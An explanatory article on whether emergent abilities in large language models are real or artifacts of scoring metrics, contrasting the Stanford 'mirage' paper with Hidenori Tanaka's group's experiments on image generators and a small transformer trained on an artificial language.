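# Hidenori Tanaka on whether emergent abilities are real or an artifact of the metric

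## The claim that emergent abilities come from the choice of metric

An emergent ability of large language models is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. A large language model is a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Its size is the number of its parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Performance on most tasks rises steadily as models grow. In 2022, however, researchers at Google and elsewhere collected dozens of cases in which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and far better beyond it. If useful abilities can arrive without warning, dangerous ones might too, so the finding mattered to people who work on AI safety.

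A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, computer scientists at Stanford University, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the metric, while the models themselves improve smoothly. A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. The physicist Hidenori Tanaka and his research group reply that this explains only some of the cases, and that a network can acquire a capability abruptly.

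Tanaka studied physics at Kyoto University and applied physics at Harvard. According to the World Economic Forum's biography, *Hidenori Tanaka*, he leads the Physics of AI Group at NTT Research, part of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, and the CBS-NTT Program in Physics of Intelligence at Harvard. NTT Research split the group off from an older laboratory in April 2025 and named Maya Okawa and Ekdeep Singh Lubana as its other core members (NTT Research, 2025). The group is called the Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group in company press releases and Physics of Artificial Intelligence Laboratories on its web page, *PAI Lab*.

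The group's case rests on co-authored papers, but Tanaka has also answered the mirage claim himself. In March 2024 he said in NTT Research's *AI Learning Curves and Neural Network Training* that "the story is not as simple as that." He compared a hard task to learning quantum mechanics, which requires linear algebra, classical mechanics, and electricity and magnetism. A mathematical word problem likewise requires several capabilities at once. Tanaka (2024) presented the same idea in his slides for a talk, *Natural Science of Artificial Intelligence for Trustworthy and Energy-Efficient AI*, where he set learning curves from his group's experiments beside published curves for language models under the heading "Compositionality underlies the emergence."

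### What counts as emergent

Both sides start from the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it "but is present in larger models." The paper's first example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then scored far above it. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose similarly at 68 billion. A straight line extended from the small models' scores would have been flat, and Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolation from small models cannot predict such abilities.

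Schaeffer and his co-authors take two marks of emergence from this literature. The first is sharpness, meaning that an ability seems to go from absent to present almost at once. The second is unpredictability, meaning that nobody could have said in advance at what model size this would happen. The one-sentence definition does not strictly require sharpness, since an ability that grew gradually would also be missing in small models and present in large ones. The mirage claim is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns sharp and unpredictable changes, and nobody in the dispute denies that large models can do things small ones cannot.

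Wei and colleagues had already warned that a metric requiring an exact match over a long answer could hide small cumulative gains and make them look like a leap. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' underlying predictions were improving even at sizes where the scores were near chance. But they thought the choice of metric was at best an incomplete explanation, because the same leaps appear in classification tasks, where a model only picks a label and can't be partly right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo added a quantitative model, testable predictions, and an answer to the point about classification.

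### How a smooth improvement becomes a jump

Language models produce text in tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a digit. During training, developers track the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one. Many experiments have found that this loss, averaged over a body of text, falls along a smooth curve called a power law as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues assume such a curve for illustration. For a model with N parameters,

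loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0,

and the chance p of getting one token right is therefore

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which climbs smoothly towards 1 as N increases.

Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and the researcher awards a point only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent of each other, the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

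accuracy ≈ p^L.

A different metric, token edit distance, counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving aside answers of the wrong length, its expected value is the number of tokens times the per-token error:

edit distance ≈ L(1 − p).

With a five-token answer, L = 5, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same progress:

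| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Exact-match accuracy (p^5) | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, p rises by the same amount and the expected number of errors falls by exactly one. Accuracy barely changes at first, then rises by 0.14, then by 0.42. On a chart of accuracy against model size, the first two models look incapable and the last looks competent.

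A small test set makes this worse. The model in the first row gets about one answer in 400 entirely right, so it has a nearly four in five chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. The researcher then records the ability as absent, even though the model would occasionally succeed on a larger test. Schaeffer and colleagues list this as a second cause of apparent emergence. The third is plotting too few large models, which can make a gradual improvement look sudden.

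For classification tasks, they argue that multiple-choice grading also has a sharp threshold. An answer usually scores 1 if the model gives the correct option its highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model whose probability for the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from 0 to 1 on that question. The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950, changes gradually. With two options, it is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability of the correct answer, so the same increase changes it from 0.26 to 0.24.

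The model is deliberately crude. A footnote acknowledges that the independence assumption is false, but defends it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. Miranda also pointed out, in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), that accuracy is an exponential function of the loss even when the answer is a single token. A long answer therefore amplifies a bend already present in the accuracy curve.

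### The tests

In the cleanest test, Schaeffer and colleagues asked the four GPT-3 models then open to the public, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The models showed the familiar jump in accuracy when the answer was four or five digits long. When the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance rose smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions to measure accuracy more finely. Every model, including the smallest, then scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L implies.

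This is strong evidence that the small models had some arithmetic ability that the original scoring missed. It is weaker evidence that the ability improved smoothly with size, because only four models were tested. The largest had about 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the results can't show whether there was a sudden change between those two sizes.

Outsiders could query GPT-3 but few other models, so the researchers used published BIG-Bench results for the rest. They reasoned that if emergence were a property of a model and a task, it should appear under any reasonable metric. They looked for it with an existing "emergence score," which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. The score is high when performance stays flat across many sizes and then jumps. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics,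 at most 5 showed possible emergence. Because a high score only suggests emergence, they also examined a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. Two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases on that list.

How much that figure proves depends on how often each metric is used in the first place. If most tasks rely on those two, most jumps would fall under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues have a partial reply, which is that BIG-Bench often scores one task by several metrics, and the jumps do not show up under the others. They add a statistical worry. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, there are so many combinations to search that a few would probably look like leaps by luck. (Those figures multiply to roughly 90,000; the paper gives about a million.)

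BIG-Bench does make LaMDA's outputs available, so the researchers could repeat the direct comparison. They picked tasks on which the LaMDA models showed emergence under multiple-choice grading, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score.

In the last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce sudden abilities in networks that process images, where researchers had not reported any. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they defined a metric that counts only the pictures rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, and for certain cutoffs an abrupt "reconstruction ability" appeared. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when a network classified every image in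 a group correctly. Miranda called this an interventional experiment, one that changes only the metric and checks whether a jump appears. The results show that a metric is enough to create the appearance of emergence. They don't show that it did so in the cases Wei and colleagues had listed, and the evidence for that comes mainly from the rescored GPT-3 and LaMDA results.

### How far the claim reaches

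The claim applies to "a particular task and model family" and to "fixed model outputs." The second condition makes the argument hard to dispute within those limits, because if the same answers produce a jump under one metric and a gentle slope under another, the difference can only come from the scoring.

The underlying improvement may still be sudden on some tasks. The mathematical model assumes that the loss falls smoothly, and the main support for this is a pattern in averages over large amounts of text. An average can fall smoothly while the loss on one task drops suddenly. Wei gives a possible example in his 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. On a task of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, the cross-entropy loss has a large kink. He also found BIG-Bench tasks where scores that award partial credit still rise sharply at the same threshold as the strict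 ones. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, that some jumps remain with continuous metrics and single-step predictions.

Wei also objects to what is being counted as an ability. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and Wei sees little use in giving credit for 37. Miranda answers that teachers give partial credit. A pupil who forgets to carry a one still earns some marks, and nobody concludes that the pupil cannot do mathematics. Rescoring answers cannot settle this disagreement, as the paper partly concedes when it says that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

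In the paper's section on limitations, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo write that readers should not take it as claiming that language models "cannot display emergent abilities," only that some previously reported ones appear to be mirages. According to the article in which Tanaka gave his reply, they answered their title's question with a plain yes, which is stronger than what they published. In a May 2023 preprint, they had judged the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, although that version already carried the disclaimer (Schaeffer et al., 2023). In the final text, they changed this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and added that a rival account could be true of some cases while theirs is true of others. In the rival account, the power law itself breaks at certain sizes and the ability really does appear abruptly.

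Their public remarks have moved in the same direction. Schaeffer said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that the mirage exists only because of the metric, and that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." Koyejo said more cautiously in Quanta Magazine the following year that strong claims of emergence come as much from the measurement as from the models. In a September 2024 podcast interview, Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford*, Schaeffer said that "the jury is definitely still out" and that perhaps models can have emergent abilities after all. He now drew the lesson from the paper that predicting what a model will be able to do means considering together how the model improves, how much test data there is and which metric scores the answers. He and other co-authors took up that problem in a separate paper in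 2024.

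## The case from image generators: combined skills and hidden capabilities

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo worked mainly with finished language models, whose training they could not observe. Tanaka's group trained small image generators from scratch and tested them repeatedly during training. The group also designed the training data, so it knew exactly which concepts the data contained and which combinations were missing. Wei and colleagues measured emergence by comparing models of different sizes, whereas Tanaka's group measured it in a single network as training proceeded.

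### Learning to draw a small blue triangle

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. Their model takes three values instead of a written prompt: shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). The training images included only four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one respect. They used the other four to test compositional generalization, the ability to combine learned concepts in ways that never appeared in training.

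The researchers define concept distance as the number of concepts in which two combinations differ. Three of the missing combinations are at distance 1 from the nearest training example, and the small blue triangle is at distance 2.

After each epoch, or pass through the training data, Okawa and colleagues generated 50 images of each combination and used simple classifiers to check shape, color and size. The model got shapes and sizes roughly right by the fourth epoch, but its output was strongly biased toward red until about the tenth. Around epoch 20 it began to produce blue objects at distance 1. The small blue triangle appeared suddenly around epoch 40. When the researchers added a fourth concept, a black or white background, the model again learned the combinations in order of distance. CelebA, a public collection of celebrity face photographs, gave roughly the same order, with one exception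 that the group attributes to a gender imbalance in the data.

The group's explanation is that a combined task requires every part at once, so that progress on the parts multiplies. It proposes that this "partially" accounts for the jumps in large networks, and illustrates the idea with a toy model. Suppose a task needs n skills, and at each time step the network has a probability p of acquiring each one it still lacks. The skills are independent and the network never loses one. After t steps, the probability that it has all of them is

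P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.05, a single skill and a five-skill task develop like this:

| Time step (t) | One skill | All five skills |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

At step 10 the network will almost certainly fail the five-skill task, although it has a 40% chance of having any given skill. Extra skills add relatively little delay, because the waiting time grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills. The network reaches even odds of success at about step 40 for a five-skill task and about step 84 for a fifty-skill task. Okawa and colleagues infer that a network that trains for long enough would show "an explosion of capabilities."

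The formula explains why combined abilities appear late better than why they appear suddenly. The five-skill task takes about 56 steps to climb from a probability of 0.1 to 0.9, while a single skill takes about 43. On a linear time axis, the combined curve therefore stays flat for a while and then rises no faster than its parts. The rise looks much more like a jump on a logarithmic axis, which researchers normally use for model size, because the five-skill climb covers a fourfold increase in elapsed time and the single-skill climb covers a 22-fold increase.

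### Is the product the ability or the metric?

This is nearly the same formula as the mirage claim's p^L, with skills in place of tokens. Okawa and colleagues cite the mirage paper as concurrent work "making similar claims." They also tried an additive score, which gives separate credit for shape, color and size, and it rose smoothly where the multiplicative score jumped. They call that smoothness deceptive. If someone asks for a small blue triangle and gets a small red one, the image is wrong but still earns two thirds of the additive score.

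The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a related argument in December 2023, in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*. He imagines an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak still rejects the conclusion that all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, require every step in a series to go right. People often don't know how to break such a task into parts until they have solved it, so they can't construct a smoothly rising score in advance.

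Defenders of the mirage claim can accept nearly all of this. The athlete's legs never changed abruptly, and Barak's point is about usefulness and predictability. Defenders can also say that none of the skills multiplied together to produce the small blue triangle improved suddenly.

That reading can be tested because Okawa and colleagues also plotted the three components separately. For the small blue triangle, color stayed weak until the last stage of training and kept the combined score low. Once the shape and size scores are close to 1, the product is almost the same as the color score, so most of the late jump must have come from color itself. This fits neither explanation well. Under the mirage reading, each component should improve smoothly, and under the multiplicative account, there should be several half-learned skills whose shortfalls compound.

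It also shows how an additive score can mislead. If color jumped from 0 to 1 while shape and size stayed at 1, the average of the three would rise only from 0.67 to 1. Averaging makes a jump in one component look smaller, just as multiplying exaggerates small gains in several. It is harder to establish whether color really changed suddenly, because the classifier had to choose between red and blue. A triangle that drifted gradually through purple would still have switched labels at one point.

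The color result also conflicts with the toy model, in which a learned skill is available for every task. The actual network could make some unseen combinations blue by epoch 20 but needed about 20 more epochs to do it for a small triangle. It therefore did not learn to make things blue as a single skill.

Later work gives the independence assumption some support. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained models on two to four visual skills together and then requested a value outside the training range for one of them. The models mostly stayed accurate on the other skills, but an out-of-range position could also reduce accuracy on size, rotation and shape. The tests used models that had finished training, so they leave open whether networks acquire the skills independently.

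*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) bears more directly on the dispute. Farid and colleagues extended the shapes and faces experiments to several kinds of generator, and counted an image as correct only if the classifiers picked the right value for every concept. Their diffusion model works on a compressed version of each picture. The model's progress on unseen combinations was gradual when the compression used continuous values and more abrupt when it used a fixed set of discrete codes, though the final accuracy was comparable. The task and the scoring rule were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference by itself. Something about how the networks learned must have differed, but Farid and colleagues left the cause for future work.

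Diffusion models can also learn to combine skills gradually. In *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025), models trained on simple artificial grammars learned the rules one level of the hierarchy at a time. Models trained on real text and images produced output that stayed coherent over longer stretches as training continued.

### Abilities that ordinary prompting misses

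In the group's second paper, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) ask whether a network can be capable of producing a combination before it does so on request. They borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it in a particular situation. For example, a bilingual person who normally speaks one language is still competent in the other.

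They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested them on small blue ones. They tracked the learning in what they call concept space, a graph with one axis for each concept. Here, one axis shows how reliably the model gets the color right, and the other shows how reliably it gets the size right. As training proceeds, the model's output for a given prompt traces a path across the graph.

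The speed of learning depends on what the group calls concept signal, which measures how much an image changes when the value of a concept changes:

σ_i = |∂G(z)/∂z_i|,

where z is the list of concept values, z_i is one of them, and G is the process that turns the list into an image. A vivid red and a vivid blue give a strong color signal, and two similar purplish shades give a weak one. When Park and colleagues increased the contrast between the colors, the model learned color in fewer steps, and a greater difference in size likewise sped up the learning of size. If size had the stronger signal, the model at first answered a request for a small blue circle with a small red one, which was a combination it had seen. Later, the path turned sharply towards blue. The researchers suspected that the network had acquired the ability to vary color and size separately at this turn, even though it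 was still producing wrong images.

To test this, they took saved copies of the network from different points in training and tried two alternatives to the ordinary prompt:

- In overprompting, they asked for an exaggerated blue. The ordinary blue was a mix of 0.4 red, 0.4 green and 0.6 blue, and the most extreme request was 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95.
- In a latent intervention, they altered the numbers that the network computes internally from the prompt, adding a "blue" component and subtracting a "large" one.

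In five runs from different random starting points, both methods consistently produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps onward. Ordinary prompting worked only after about 8,000 steps in some runs, and never in others. Park and colleagues call an ability that is present but not brought out by ordinary prompting a hidden capability. They also put the part of the finished network that processes the prompt into earlier copies of the network, which brought out the ability early in some runs but not all.

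The gap was much wider with CelebA faces. The researchers held back pictures of women wearing hats, and the model never learned to produce them from an ordinary prompt in 2 million training steps. With latent interventions, accuracy began to rise at about 500,000 steps. Incomplete descriptions led to a similar gap in a separate experiment with colored shapes. When half of the prompts for red triangles omitted the color, overprompting still produced the unseen blue triangle with 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompting failed in three of five runs even after 2,000.

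Park and colleagues acknowledge that their combinations are simple, that real concepts are often hierarchical or relational, and that most of their evidence comes from synthetic data. They did not test for statistical significance, on the grounds that most of their conclusions were qualitative.

### Did the hidden ability arrive suddenly?

These results give some support to both sides. The same network appears to gain an ability at 6,000 steps, at 8,000 or never, depending on how the researcher tests for it. This supports the mirage side, since an abrupt rise under ordinary prompting evidently does not mark when the network gained the ability. But the parallel is inexact, because Schaeffer and colleagues changed how they scored a fixed set of answers, while Park and colleagues changed the request and got different answers.

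The group also reports, however, that the underlying ability itself appears suddenly. None of the methods worked before about 6,000 training steps. Then both alternatives to ordinary prompting began to work at about the same time, with little variation between runs. Park and colleagues hypothesize that learning a concept is a phase transition, a qualitative change that happens when some control variable passes a threshold. Ordinary prompting may then start to work arbitrarily later.

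If the mirage claim is right about sudden changes in general, this one should depend on an all-or-nothing score. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) cites the hidden-capabilities study as evidence of emergence under "continuous metrics." This is only partly correct. The paths in concept space do use a continuous score, the average of the probabilities that the classifiers assign. But the graph has no time axis, so a sharp corner shows that learning changed direction, not how quickly it did so. Park and colleagues reproduce the corners with a simple mathematical model in which the target moves along a smooth S-shaped curve.

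The comparison between 6,000 and 8,000 steps uses accuracy instead. For overprompting, the researchers tried five strengths of blue and report the best "joint accuracy", which requires both color and size to be right. Farid and colleagues likewise say the group's criterion requires the correct choice on every concept. The main evidence for a sudden hidden capability therefore comes from the kind of score that Schaeffer and colleagues warn about.

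This leaves room for a gradual explanation. If the network's response to the color part of the prompt grew steadily, an exaggerated blue would push the image across the classifier's boundary earlier than an ordinary one, and the ability would seem to arrive at a different time for each strength of blue. Because Park and colleagues report only the best of the five, their result can't show whether this happened. They do have one piece of evidence against it, which comes from varying guidance, a standard setting in diffusion models that amplifies the influence of the prompt. They reasoned that if the ability had grown gradually, the sharp turn should fade as they increased guidance, but it remained at every level they tried.

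*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025), a paper from Imperial College London, provides independent evidence that abilities can be hidden. The researchers trained models on pictures of one colored shape partly covering another. In one experiment, they removed every picture with a square in front. Prompting could not produce the missing arrangement. Steering, which adds a fitted vector to the model's internal representation of the prompt, produced it more than half the time. In another experiment, every blue shape at the back was a circle and every circle at the back was blue. Steering could separate the two concepts to a moderate degree, but prompting could not.

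Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues point out that their method needs pictures of the target combination to fit the vector. Some of what looks like a hidden ability may have come from those pictures. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by building their interventions from separate directions for "blue" and "large." The Imperial study tested models after training, so it supports the claim that prompting underestimates what a model can do, but it doesn't show how suddenly the ability formed.

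Chance differences between training runs complicate the question further. Sethi and colleagues trained ten copies of a model to rotate an arrow, varying only their random starting points, and tested them on angles outside the training range. Four copies were accurate to within two degrees on average, while three had average errors above 30 degrees. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives a general explanation for such splits. As models grow, the probability that a training run succeeds can change continuously, even though most individual runs either clearly succeed or clearly fail. This can produce a sharp breakthrough even when the metric is a continuous loss. Ordinary prompting in the small-blue-circle experiment fits that pattern, since some runs succeeded and others never did. The interventions fit it less well because they worked in all five runs, at nearly the same step.

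## How Tanaka's group defines emergence, and its objections to the mirage paper

The evidence that image generators learn abruptly rested mainly on all-or-nothing scores. Lubana and colleagues, including Tanaka, returned to the question with text, training a small network on an artificial language and tracking its loss as well as its scores. They also proposed a definition of emergence. They call the mirage claim credible but "certainly not the complete story," and they raised three objections to it.

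### A definition in three parts

Lubana and colleagues complain that nobody in machine learning had defined emergence, so that researchers apply the word to unrelated phenomena. Wei and colleagues had in fact defined it, but only by comparing smaller models with larger ones. The group calls a capability emergent if three conditions hold as the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power increases:

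- Performance improves discontinuously on a task that requires the capability.
- Several tasks show such an improvement at the same time.
- The model learns a regularity in the process that generated the data, and the sudden progress correlates with learning it.

An isolated jump on one test could satisfy Wei and colleagues' definition but not the group's. The group reasons that tasks which improve together probably share some regularity, and that the network has just learned it. Its example is in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. A model that learns how earlier text helps to predict the next token gets better at many tasks at once. In the group's view, emergence is the learning of the regularity, and the new abilities are its visible effect.

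The idea comes from physics, where a phase is a range of conditions in which a system's properties change fairly smoothly. Physicists detect a phase transition with an order parameter, which measures whether a particular structure has formed. When a gas condenses, the order parameter is its density, which jumps. When a liquid freezes, the order parameter is how regularly neighboring particles line up. In a neural network, the amount of training data can be treated like temperature. The group wants researchers to look for order parameters in neural networks too, in the form of tests that show whether a network has learned one specific regularity that many tasks depend on.

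The definition is loose in places. Lubana and colleagues deliberately leave "regularity" informal, so a researcher who looked hard enough after the fact might find one behind almost any jump. They also require only a correlation. Their 2024 preprint required the structure to be "instrumental to learning the capability," but they dropped that phrase from the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025.

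David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who work on complex systems and neuroscience, define emergence more strictly in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). They use the term for new higher-level properties that can be captured by a much simpler description with far fewer variables. A leap in a test score does not establish that such a property exists. The order parameters that Tanaka's group uses come closer because they identify what the network has learned, but they mostly measure its output and reveal little about how it works inside.

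### The artificial language

A grammar first produces each sentence of the language as a string of parts of speech, such as adjective, subject, adverb, verb, preposition, adjective, object. A program then fills in the words, following rules about which ones go together. In the group's English illustration, a tall man can walk slowly to a short building, but a tall telephone cannot. The network receives only arbitrary labels such as "subj5."

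The standard version has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, both divided equally among 10 classes. The entities serve as subjects and objects. Every property in a class is valid for every entity in that class, but the training sentences link each entity to only a random 15% of them, about 270 of 1,800. To learn the rest, the network must infer which entities are in the same class, so this is another test of compositional generalization.

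Lubana and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind the GPT models, with only two layers. Each iteration used 128 new sentences, with few repeats, so training time also measures the amount of data. The task was to produce any valid sentence in 80% of the training examples, to unscramble a shuffled sentence in 10%, and to write a sentence that contained given words in the other 10%. The results are averages over three runs with different random starting points.

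The network learned the language in three stages:

| Iterations | What the network learned | Score | Effect on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | Grammar | Rapid rise in grammatical sentences | More tokens in the right place when unscrambling |
| About 1,000 | Which subjects, verbs and objects go together | From near zero to near perfect | Loss drops on all tasks; unscrambling and writing from given words improve suddenly soon after |
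| On the order of 10,000 | Which descriptions suit which entities | From just above 10% to 30–35% | Both tasks start improving again after a short delay |

Two results link the gains to the regularities more strongly than their timing does. First, the improvement in unscrambling after iteration 1,000 came mainly from sentences that require only grammar and the subject–verb–object rules. Second, when the group increased the number of descriptive properties, the network took longer to learn the descriptions and to unscramble descriptive sentences, but it learned grammar and the subject–verb–object rules at the same point in training.

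Guessing scores 10% on descriptions, because there are ten classes. Lubana and colleagues estimate that after about 10,000 iterations, a network that had only memorized pairs from its training sentences would score 15%, or 20% at best. The real network eventually reached 30–35%, and they conclude that it was inferring pairs it had never seen. It had seen more pairs by then, but memorizing every pair the training sentences can contain would bring the score to only 25%.

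A bigger problem is that the group measured this score on sentences the network composed freely, so a network that had memorized some pairs could beat the estimate by using those pairs more often, without having learned the classes. The group also found that the network gave much lower probabilities to sentences that mixed classes, but memorization could cause some of that difference too.

### "Nonlinear" or "discontinuous"

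The published definition uses the word "discontinuous," while the preprint uses "nonlinear." Neither word fits all three stages. "Discontinuous" is a fair description of the subject–verb–object score, which rises almost vertically. But the score for descriptions begins to climb only after a long plateau, and then roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. The paper calls this a "sudden change of slope," so the curve bends sharply but doesn't jump. The group's theory of this stage, based on percolation, also predicts a quantity that grows continuously past a threshold.

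"Nonlinear", by contrast, is too broad. The mirage claim's p^L curve is nonlinear, so a pure scoring artifact could meet the preprint's condition for improvement on a task. The results support a condition between the two, an abrupt change in either the network's performance or its rate of improvement. The difference between these two changes matters because Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo dispute sharp jumps from absent to present, and a slow climb from a plateau is much less of a jump.

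Scoring may also make the early stages look more sudden than they are. A sentence counts as grammatical only if all of it is grammatical, and sentences run from 4 to 75 tokens, so small gains per token could look like a large jump. The group guards against this by also measuring the loss, which changes suddenly at the boundaries between stages too. At the last boundary, however, the drop in loss on unscrambling and on writing from given words is small enough that the paper shows it in enlarged insets.

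### Jumps under continuous metrics

Lubana and colleagues first object that continuous metrics, which register every small gain, sometimes jump too. In their clearest example, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (*Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, 2024) trained a network to fill in missing numbers in a seven-by-seven grid. Each grid follows a hidden pattern, so the visible numbers constrain the missing ones. The researchers hid about 30% of the entries and measured the mean squared error, which falls whenever an answer gets closer to the true value.

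The error stayed level until around step 15,000 of 50,000, then fell suddenly. Before the drop, the network copied the visible numbers and put values near zero in the gaps. Its error on the missing entries was 0.22, about what always guessing zero would give. By the end of training, that error was 0.013.

Gopalani and colleagues also tested how much the network relied on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on other parts of its input. They forced it to attend equally to every position. Early in training this made no difference to the missing entries, but at the end of training it raised the error back to 0.22. So the network had begun to solve the problem differently, which a change of metric cannot explain. Lubana is an author of both papers, so this result is not independent support. The group also cites work by Angelica Chen and others, who found a sudden drop in the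 loss of the language model BERT as it learned syntax.

Defenders of the mirage claim can reply that these experiments examine a different kind of change. Schaeffer and colleagues question sharp changes "as a function of model scale," whereas Gopalani and colleagues, like Lubana and colleagues, followed a network through training. The group blurs this difference when it summarizes the mirage paper as saying that models improve continuously "during training." A network could learn a skill suddenly during training even if final scores rose gradually with network size.

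The third study the group cites, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to the original question. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 language models and plotted their scores on 12 tests against their overall loss. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Models of different sizes followed the same curve.

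Du and colleagues also plotted the probability the model assigned to the correct answer for the two sets of exam questions, and the threshold remained. Since larger models reach a lower loss on the same amount of text, they infer that there must be a threshold in model size as well. Their direct evidence for this is thinner and comes mainly from saved copies of three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, because the smaller models in a second experiment never rose clearly above chance on those four tests. Performance also climbed gradually past the threshold, so this is another corner in the curve.

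### From training time to model size

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) connect the two kinds of comparison in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They examined five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers.

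The probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing varied at random between runs, but larger models jumped earlier on average. Some of the smaller models never jumped, while all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. So if training stops at a fixed point, sudden learning within each run can produce a difference between model sizes.

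Baherwani and colleagues also tested what caused the jump. They took attention patterns from the copy of the network saved just after it and imposed them on the copy saved just before. Patterns from 16 or fewer components were enough to restore most of the missing performance, so the earlier copy had evidently lacked little besides the right attention patterns.

Probability is a continuous metric, but it can make steady improvement look more sudden because it is an exponential function of the loss. If the loss on a token falls steadily from 5 to 0, more than 60% of the rise in probability comes in the last fifth of the fall. This effect can hardly explain a leap within 1,000 steps, but the loss would be a cleaner measure.

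The researchers did measure loss in an artificial task. A network received 16 random binary digits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on three of the originals. The loss stayed on long plateaus and fell in sharp steps. In the step they examined closely, two attention components had just learned to attend to the three digits that determined one of the outputs. When the researchers nudged attention toward the right digits from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost at once. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, likewise found that such attention patterns take longer to learn when the input is longer or the data more varied.

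These results come from outside Tanaka's group and show that abrupt learning also occurs outside the group's artificial language. However, they concern elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated abilities behave the same way. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps while other discontinuities persist, including splits between training runs that succeed and those that fail.

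### Whether single tokens improve smoothly

Lubana and colleagues also object to the power law in the mirage paper's mathematical model. They accept such a law for averages over many tokens but consider it extremely unlikely for an individual token, and they cite later work by Schaeffer himself in which progress on individual tokens could be discontinuous. In the group's own experiment, the loss on separate tasks sometimes dropped suddenly, while the overall loss was much smoother.

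Schaeffer and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, writing that they did not need the power law to hold and used it "for illustrative purposes." Their argument works with any smooth curve, so showing that tokens depart from a power law does little to weaken it.

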